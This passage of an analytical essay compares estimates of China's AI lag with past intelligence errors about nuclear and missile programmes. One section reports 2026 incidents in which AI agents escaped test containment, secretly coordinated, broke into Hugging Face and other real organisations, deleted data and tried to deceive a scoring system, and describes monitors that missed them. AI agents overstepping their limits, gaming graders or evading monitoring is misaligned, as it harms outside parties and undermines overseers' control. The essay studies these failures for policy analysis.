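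Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange if Anthropic's counts are taken at face value. At that length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total a little over a billion tokens, whereas distilling R1 into another model took about four billion. Distillation therefore cannot account for much of what DeepSeek built, unless the company made many exchanges that Anthropic missed or used other American models. The same calculation gives more than 200 billion tokens for Alibaba, enough to matter a great deal.

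Distillation also has technical limits. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62 and one with 1.5 billion scored 34. Models trained this way may do better on popular tests than on other work, which would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that copying matters less than people think. Models now learn to reason mainly by practising on tasks whose answers a program can check. The hard parts are building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on and keeping the training stable. Training on a rival's answers helps a model get started, but DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without such examples. Epoch agrees that a laboratory must do this practice-based training itself, but still guesses that distillation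 reduces the compute needed several-fold.

### How much of China's progress is American?

No one has measured how much of each non-American release derives from public American models. SCSP warns that the convergence of US and Chinese scores does not show what caused it. *America First*, an essay written after Kimi K3's release, found only a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, whose confidence in it was unclear. The essay called for a new statistic to measure this proportion.

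In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, bought training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as tools. The proportion matters, they explain, because a government considering slowing its own companies needs to know how large the lead would be if they slowed, and the current lag does not show that.

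Suppose the United States leads by 7 points on Epoch's index, Chinese models gain 14 points a year, and American progress stops. If none of the Chinese gain depends on new American models, China catches up in six months. If half of it does, that half stops too, and catching up takes a year. If three-quarters does, it takes two years. The current lag is six months in all three cases.

This calculation is crude, because a follower can keep copying an existing model until it has caught up. But copying does little for a country that is already level with the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, conclude that slowing American companies would slow China too, because China would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the number requested in *America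 First*.

Theft would greatly change any estimate of the lead, because a model's weights are a set of files, and whoever copies them has the whole model without training anything. The Soviet Union needed mines and reactors to use the atomic secrets it stole, but a thief of weights needs only chips to run them on. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that in July 2026 a security start-up, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. That doesn't show that Hacktron could have stolen a frontier model's weights. But a government has far more resources than a start-up, and Parrack, citing RAND's work, says that American laboratories are not on course to keep one out. Even with stolen weights, China would run fewer copies of the model than the United States, because theft would not increase its supply of chips.

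### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the lags in the previous section compare public models. If American companies hold their best models back for *m* months and Chinese companies for *n*, the real lag is the public lag plus *m* − *n*. For example, if the public lag is six months, and American companies hold models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real lag is nine months.

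There is some evidence about *m*. OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model in September 2026 because of safety concerns, so at least one company had a model that rivals could not buy or test. Epoch points out that American companies could keep their strongest models to themselves or to chosen customers, which would also deprive rivals of outputs to use for distillation. A withheld model can still help its owner's researchers build the next one. A policy that delays only releases would therefore shrink the public lag while the real lag stayed the same or grew.

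Far less is known about *n*. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says that China runs unreleased models and that outsiders have limited visibility into them. This is surely true, but it isn't evidence that those models are better. Chinese companies have had commercial reasons to publish strong models quickly, and the compute estimates make it unlikely that any of them has secretly trained a model on an American scale. It is easy to believe that China's unreleased models are a month or two ahead of its public ones. Epoch notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and if others follow, tests of open-weight models will measure less of what China has.

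The Cipher Brief adds that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so a lead of a few months may have no military value. This argument holds for equipment that soldiers must learn to use, but it is less convincing for a model that finds software flaws, because a government can use such a model as soon as it has one.

### Could the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack starts from the compute figures and asks whether the United States could "pace" AI, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other industry leaders have proposed. He defines pacing as holding frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute it uses, while continuing to deploy AI. He assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and considers only whether China would overtake the United States.

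Parrack argues that the United States has about nine times China's compute, but several companies share it, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. He also argues that research does not speed up in proportion to compute, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He estimates that, at equal capability, 3.5 times the compute gives perhaps 1.9 times the research speed. These figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

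An American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 1/3.5, or 29 per cent, of its own compute. With 57 per cent, it would have twice the Chinese amount and, under the square-root rule, would work about 1.4 times as fast. It could spend the remaining 43 per cent on safety and security and still extend its lead. The 29 per cent figure does not depend on the square-root rule because, if the researchers are equally good, equal compute should give roughly equal speed under any such rule. The rule does determine how quickly an American laboratory could recover a lost lead.

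Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1, and China used half of its unit for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This assumes that the United States as a whole matches China's research only once. If four American laboratories each matched it, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1, which is still overwhelming.

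*Keeping up with the GPTs* tests the first half of this argument by examining whether laboratories with a tenth of the frontier's compute can compete. Such laboratories could invent better methods, but richer ones can afford more experiments and pay more for talent. They could reproduce published or leaked ideas, as several did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but a new training run might take three months, and the leaders copy too. They could also distil the leaders' models, which is the only one of the three approaches that clearly favours the poorer side. Epoch tentatively concludes that these approaches together narrow a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

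This supports Parrack's national comparison more than his comparison of laboratories. A several-fold saving might cover most or all of a 3.5-fold gap. The laboratory ratio also depends on which pair is compared, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch's evidence suggests that the best-supplied Chinese laboratories could catch up with a slowed American frontier. Passing it is harder, because distillation gives a model few capabilities that its teacher lacks, so the full 3.5-fold gap applies beyond that point.

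### Three ways the argument could fail

The most serious of Parrack's three objections concerns what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. By Epoch's figures, China had about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or nearly two million with smuggled and rented chips. OpenAI had 1.7 million and used about half, or 0.85 million, for research. A Chinese national project with half of the country's compute, or 0.5 to one million H100-equivalents, could thus have roughly equalled OpenAI's research effort and eliminated the 3.5 to 1 advantage. These figures do not support Parrack's claim that each American laboratory could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own.

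But pooling the chips would be difficult. They belong to competing companies and come from different makers, and Beijing cannot simply seize those it rents abroad. The United States also has a lot of compute it could draw on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's supply is outside the top laboratories, and Google alone owned about five million H100-equivalents. The 9-to-1 ratio does not show whether Washington could bring such companies together in time, which is a political question.

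His next objection is that export controls might fail while the United States slows down. The controls have already partly failed, and the 9 to 1 ratio depends on them. But a cap on research does not stop American companies from buying chips, so pacing need not reduce the ratio. Even rented compute, which is forecast to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, is growing more slowly than the world's 3.3-fold annual rate. A sudden change of policy would do more harm than gradual leakage, particularly if China obtained better chipmaking machines. Somala and Bye do not expect China to make such machines itself until after 2030.

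The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. On Parrack's figures, it could recover. A laboratory three months behind that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over three months. But someone would first have to notice the loss, and a Chinese model in internal use would not appear in any public test. If that model were already speeding up Chinese research, the 1.9 figure's assumption of equal capability would no longer hold.

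## What AI developers expected of their own control, and what happened

A state that leads in AI gains less from its lead if it cannot rely on its models to do what it wants. Suppose each task an American AI agent completes is worth 1, but one task in 10,000 goes wrong and causes damage worth 5,000. The damage averages 0.5 per task, which leaves a net value of 0.5. If a rival's weaker agents do work worth 0.8 per task and cause the same damage only once in 100,000 tasks, their net value is 0.75 per task, which is more than the rival would get from the American agents.

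Nobody has good figures for these rates. Until the summer of 2026, outsiders relied largely on what developers reported about their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which made it possible to compare what the developers had expected with what happened.

### Precautions and their gap

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. That spring METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group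 of agents running without human knowledge. The companies therefore had an outside warning before July.

AI developers were already taking precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding work.

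But neither company fully protected its tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests with some safeguards switched off to see what a model can do without them. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had checked the isolation of its test environment and did not run its monitors there. Both companies had in effect made an optimistic error about control by judging that a model could not get out during a test.

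### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had allowed neither. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. After an outage in early July, security staff closed the gaps they knew about and testing resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not realise that the agents had been communicating.

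The agents soon set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, more than seven weeks after its staff had seen the first signs. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

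The attack was much larger than people first thought. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated independently and found that about 700 agents, rather than one or two, attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating.

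Much of this effort did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the answers but expected the scoring system to check how they had found them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

The test contained 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other (93/198 divided by 7/700). OpenAI could have known beforehand which tasks its models had never solved, and could have given the agents an acceptable way to give up. It now trains models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

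OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also said that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions and software around its public products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. The claim about the monitors may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent's discovery was enough to help many others.

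OpenAI had another case that month. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that a day earlier the company said it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. In each case the model was told that it had no internet access, but an outside firm's test environment had left it connected.

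Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task.

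Anthropic at first judged the three July cases to be closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew this judgement and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

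The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4 per cent chance of including such a run. But when Anthropic built a test with the same features, a faulty exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The behaviour had been rare because the model seldom faced this situation, which Anthropic had never tested. Two newer models took such actions about 30 per cent of the time, though a simulated test may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

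Anthropic's system cards, which describe each model's abilities and faults, had reported milder forms of both problems. The company says its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything so severe. One type of monitor it tried afterwards would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

Anthropic's February report was about catastrophes, so these events do not refute it. The developers made narrower mistakes in overestimating how isolated their tests were and, in Anthropic's case, underestimating how badly its models could behave.

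### Bad containment or bad behaviour?

The security company Sophos saw the incidents mainly as failures of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that the long-established basics of computer security still determine the outcome. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if someone had disconnected the tests from the internet. It adds that the models worked alone, pursued only the task they were given and never hid what they did. On this reading, the models were too persistent but had no harmful aims of their own.

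The damage was also limited. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. A company that searches its records and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank developers.

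Containment is only part of the explanation. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Faulty training can therefore produce this conduct, and better isolation would not remove it.

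The OpenAI agents were not harmless, though persistence may be an innocent motive. They cooperated across separate tests and tried to deceive the scoring system, so Anthropic's reassurances about its own models do not apply to them. The tests that encouraged models to attack also had the weakest protection, so one circumstance removed several safeguards at once, as in the Goldsboro crash.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

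In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry should slow the improvement of its models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He accepted that it had done minimal economic damage, but feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

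This forecast will be hard to score. Amodei said that agents might become capable of such an attack, so a year without one would not prove him wrong.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps. Leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

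His November follow-up turned the proposal into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

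By Fearon's reasoning, a delay that sets a company back is more convincing than a warning, since a company that only wanted attention would be reluctant to accept the setback. A six-week delay matters because, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the public has only Anthropic's word for the length of the delay and the reasons for it.

Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the proposals but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He objects that Amodei asserts but does not show that good practice can make the risks very small. The incidents somewhat support this objection, because Anthropic was investing heavily in safety when they happened.

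### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October checking whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

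The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The evidence also may not apply to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers, which is a plausible reason for removing it, but readers cannot check the conclusion without it.

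In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

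Faster research can extend the American lead in AI ability while making the models harder to control. If models improve twice as fast as before and a safety problem takes six months to fix, they will gain what used to be a year's worth of ability before the fix is ready. AI could speed up safety research too, but Anthropic reported in August that it had been creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them.

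### Racing, and the fear of China

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China could end in defeat, war, or humanity losing control of AI. The race makes loss of control more likely because it gives each side a reason to skimp on safety. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge who is ahead.

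An invented example shows why a careful company might still hurry. Suppose six more weeks of checks would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to the world, including 10 to the company, and the delay would do 1 unit of harm to the company. On average, the checks would prevent 10 units of harm to the world but only 0.1 to the company, which is less than the harm from the delay, so the company skips them. The delay would harm it less if all its competitors waited too, which is why Amodei wants common limits.

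The main objection to slowing down is that China might not wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Rendall and his co-authors say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so by rushing to win, the United States could provoke China into racing.

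Whether slowing down would make the world safer also depends on how well Chinese developers control their own models. The evidence here is almost no help in judging whether their control is better or worse than that of American developers, because METR's examination in the spring covered four American companies and no Chinese ones, and all the incidents described above involved American models.

Chinese developers that publish their models' weights face an additional difficulty. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the monitors and other safeguards that companies put around their own products, so even a careful developer cannot control how others use it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach the abilities of its July agents soon. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline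 could provide some of the missing evidence, but only if Chinese companies look for incidents and report what they find.

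## Which conditions the cases share, and whether AI shares them

The theories of war suggested seven conditions that make a bad estimate more likely. The table shows which historical cases had each condition and which error it encouraged. O stands for an optimistic error and A for an alarmist one. Brackets mean the condition was weak or partial, and a dash means it was absent or unimportant.

| Case | Main error | Hidden evidence | Interested assessor | No outside check | Proxy measure | Mirror-imaging | Closing window | No trial in advance |
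|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War plans of 1914 | Optimistic about the plans, alarmist about Russia's future | (A) | A | O | O, A | O | O, A | (O) |
| Allies on the German bomb | Alarmist | A | – | (A) | A | A | A | A |
| German physicists on the Allied bomb | Optimistic | O | (O) | O | – | O | – | O |
| Americans on the first Soviet bomb | Optimistic | O | O, A | O | O | O | – | O |
| Americans on Soviet missiles | Alarmist | A | A, O | (A) | A | A | A | A |
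| German use of gas in 1915 | Optimistic | – | – | – | – | – | – | O |
| American nuclear safety | Optimistic | – | O | O | O | – | – | O |

The lack of a trial is the only condition that appears in every row. This is less informative than it looks, because somebody would probably have corrected an easily tested judgement before it became a famous error. Hidden evidence, proxy measures and mirror-imaging occur with both kinds of error, so an analyst cannot tell from their presence which way to adjust an estimate.

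The closing window separates the cases better. It is present in the three that include an alarmist error and absent from the other four. Three windows placed at random among seven cases would match the alarmist ones one time in 35. But searching seven conditions for a pattern gives several chances to find one by luck, and another historian might fill in some cells differently. Alarm may also come first, since people who fear a rival easily come to believe that time is running out.

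The direction of the error also varied with what states were judging. They were too optimistic every time they judged their own plans or their control over a weapon, but they were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic about rivals.

### What assessors had to protect or to sell

A simpler idea is that the direction of an error depends on what the assessor has at stake. If so, people protecting a plan, a policy or a safety record should err towards optimism, and people seeking a larger budget should err towards alarm. In 1914 the German General Staff had a reason to exaggerate Russia's future strength, because it wanted a bigger army, and a reason to exaggerate its war plan's chances, because it was defending that plan. The US Air Force wanted funding for missiles, and the officials who vouched for sealed bombs were protecting their organisation's record.

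Other cases fit this pattern less well. The refugee physicists who feared a German bomb in 1939 had no programme to promote. President Truman, who according to Houghton thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American bomb, had little to gain from believing it. The CIA, which forecast 150 Soviet missiles, had no missiles of its own.

CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes a motive for alarm unrelated to budgets. Analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead the country to over-insure. They also hardly ever considered that the Soviet Union might be changing its plans in response to American programmes. If it was, over-insuring wasted money and increased the threat.

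A recent surprise can also change the direction of error. In 1950 the CIA failed to foresee the North Korean invasion in June and the Chinese intervention that autumn. According to *The Rewards of Being Wrong* in The Wilson Quarterly, American officials then feared that a Soviet attack would come much sooner than they had thought, and the Air Force's chief of staff put it only eight months away. An assessor's interests are therefore a fair guide to the direction of any error but a poor guide to whether an estimate is wrong.

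### The wider record of nuclear forecasts

Three researchers have looked beyond the famous failures and counted more systematically, and at first sight they contradict one another.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined American assessments of 16 countries' nuclear programmes, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch, in *Weapons grade*, he found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Libya's, North Korea's and Iran's. He also thought that estimates tended to follow policy. For example, warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s, as its relations with Washington worsened. However, nine out of 16 is weak evidence of a general tendency to overestimate, since 16 coin tosses would produce at least nine heads 40 per cent of the time. An earlier paper on the same question, *Misunderestimation* (2006), called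 the American record uneven, with errors in both directions.

Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, reached a much more favourable result. He wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Miller (2021) looked at close to 200 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about which countries wanted nuclear weapons, and found nearly 80 per cent correct.

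Montgomery scored countries that seemed to have pursued the bomb, while Miller scored individual judgements, many of them about countries that never tried. An agency can get a high share of judgements right and still fail in the few cases that matter most. If two of 20 countries had secret programmes, for example, an agency that answered "no" for all 20 would be right 90 per cent of the time but miss both programmes.

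Miller's most useful finding is that the analysts' predictions improved. In 1957 and 1958 they expected far too many countries to seek the bomb. Only six of the 14 predictions they made without qualification in those years came true, according to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. Between 1960 and 1966, 29 out of 31 did. Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. The appendix gives evidence against several other explanations. The Corona satellites mostly photographed nuclear programmes in countries other than those for which the estimates improved, Kennedy's greater interest in the subject came after the improvement began, and the analysts' predictions did not become vaguer.

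Accuracy also rose more for countries that officials had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, by about 70 percentage points compared with 14 for the rest. This suggests that analysts had noticed what they did not know and gone to look for it. Secrecy was also present in the years when the estimates were accurate, so hidden evidence alone cannot explain the failures.

### China's first test

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, and American forecasts came close to the right date. In the national estimate of December 1960, US intelligence judged that China could test in 1963, while Air Force analysts thought a test might come as early as late 1961, according to the National Security Archive. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a December 1962 draft in which the CIA judged that a test would most likely come "some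 years later" than 1963. The Air Force dissented and predicted 1963 or 1964. Discounting the Air Force's forecasts because it tended to favor large threats would have made a reader more accurate in 1960 but less accurate in 1962.

By July 1963, photographs had revealed a reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. The US State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) shows how analysts used it to estimate when China could test a plutonium bomb. They reasoned that the reactor could not have started before early 1962, and that its fuel would need a year inside it and another 9 to 12 months of processing. China could therefore test one in early 1964 at the earliest, but normal difficulties would delay the test to late 1964 or 1965.

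That was right only by luck, because the Chinese bomb used uranium-235 from a plant at Lanzhou. In the same estimate, the analysts had judged that this plant could not make weapons-grade material before 1966. They had expected China to use plutonium, partly because earlier nuclear powers had begun with it.

In August 1964 new photographs showed that a test site at Lop Nor could be ready in about two months. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) nevertheless judged that China lacked the material for a bomb and would not test until after the end of the year. The test came seven weeks later. The estimate did much less harm than the CIA's memorandum of September 1949 because it was open about the contradiction, acknowledging that nobody would sensibly prepare a test site unless a bomb was nearly ready and that a test that autumn was possible. On 29 September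 the State Department announced that a Chinese test was coming, to reduce its effect on world opinion.

American analysts disagreed about how dangerous a nuclear China would be, which was a separate question from when it would test a bomb. Analysts at RAND and in the State Department expected China to be cautious. A Pentagon office warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might carry the risk of 100 million American deaths. Kennedy had supported planning for a preventive attack, but the government had decided against one by the time of the test.

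### The seven conditions in AI

Evidence about released Chinese AI models is less hidden than it was for any rival's weapon in the table, because American testers can run the models. Only the evidence about unreleased models is still hidden, and the Chinese government may not see all of it either. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government had any significant idea of DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025.

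Independent testers can dispute a developer's claims about a public model, but they can do much less to check claims about what happens inside a company, as METR found at Anthropic.

Proxy measures are at least as much of a problem for AI as they were with ore and factory space. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, observes that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement about which matter, that someone can support any story by choosing carefully among them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticizes policy makers for looking mainly at chips, cloud computing and models, and neglecting the industry and energy that these depend on.

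A model lead is also weak evidence of what a government can use. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Michael Horowitz worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the US government will adopt them slowly, while China will make them later but adopt them faster. According to Graylin, the American military can take over 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive networks. As an illustration, if certification took 12 months in the United States and three in China, and Chinese models were seven months behind, China would put an equally good model into service two months before the United States.

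Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will act as you would, is common too. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) attributes a 1955 forecast that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960 to analysts' assumption that it would copy the American fleet. Many Americans now assume that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. But China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and the government has not tried to gather the country's compute in one place, which a national AGI project would need.

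Official plans are only moderate evidence, however. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, and a government can change its mind quickly. The American atomic programme went from Einstein's letter to a crash effort in about three years. Assuming that China will never hurry because it isn't hurrying now would repeat the mistake of the German physicists, who were reassured by silence.

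Belief in a closing window is strong in Washington, where many officials have thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting and decisive advantage. In the past, such a belief accompanied alarm. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would lead to preventive war, since both countries have nuclear weapons and a rival's AI programme looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

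People can test a released model many times before relying on an estimate of it, but they cannot test in advance how a much more capable model will behave or what a seven-month lead would be worth in a war. The historical pattern therefore suggests that estimates of the Chinese lag will err in both directions, mostly briefly, and that optimism about control will persist longer. This is roughly what has happened so far.

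### Who gains from which estimate

Much of what the public hears about the lead comes from people with a stake in it. For example, in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, recorded by Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute soon after Kimi K3 appeared, the host asked staff from AI companies how large the gap was.

According to an article in Transformer, American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The article draws on a longer study by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

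Others used the argument for different purposes. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar building programme to stay ahead of China, and then started a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

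For most of these purposes, the most useful claim is that the United States is slightly ahead and might lose, because spending more would not seem urgent if the lead were large, or worthwhile if the race were already lost.

People with other interests favour different estimates, as Kessler's and Sacks's estimates of Chinese chipmaking showed. Graylin, who wants narrower controls, put the gap at two or three months in the spring of 2026, when the best measurements supported four to eight. Campaigners for a slowdown have an incentive to overstate the gap, because a large lead makes slowing down look safer. Transformer also has a stake, which it discloses. Its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped the export controls, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

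None of this makes a particular claim false. Wang may have been right about Chinese spending, and some of the companies' fear is surely sincere. Mixed interests can even help correct errors, since a false claim about a public model soon reaches someone with the motive and means to refute it. During the missile gap, the people who could have refuted the Air Force had no photographs to publish. Claims about control are harder to correct, because a developer holds most of the evidence about its own models and wants customers to trust them.

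Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has compared the alarm about Chinese AI with the bomber and missile gaps. He is an insider in the competition. *Offset X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff et al., 2025) lists him as a senior adviser to SCSP, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, and Transformer names SCSP among the groups behind the policy of containing China. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) makes a similar comparison. Its title comes from *Dr. Strangelove*, a film satire in which American leaders fear falling behind the Soviet Union in mine shafts.

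The comparison with 1961 fits the claims of parity in July 2026 quite well, because the United States was ahead both times. It doesn't fit the years before DeepSeek's R1, when prominent Americans thought the US lead was much longer than it was.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

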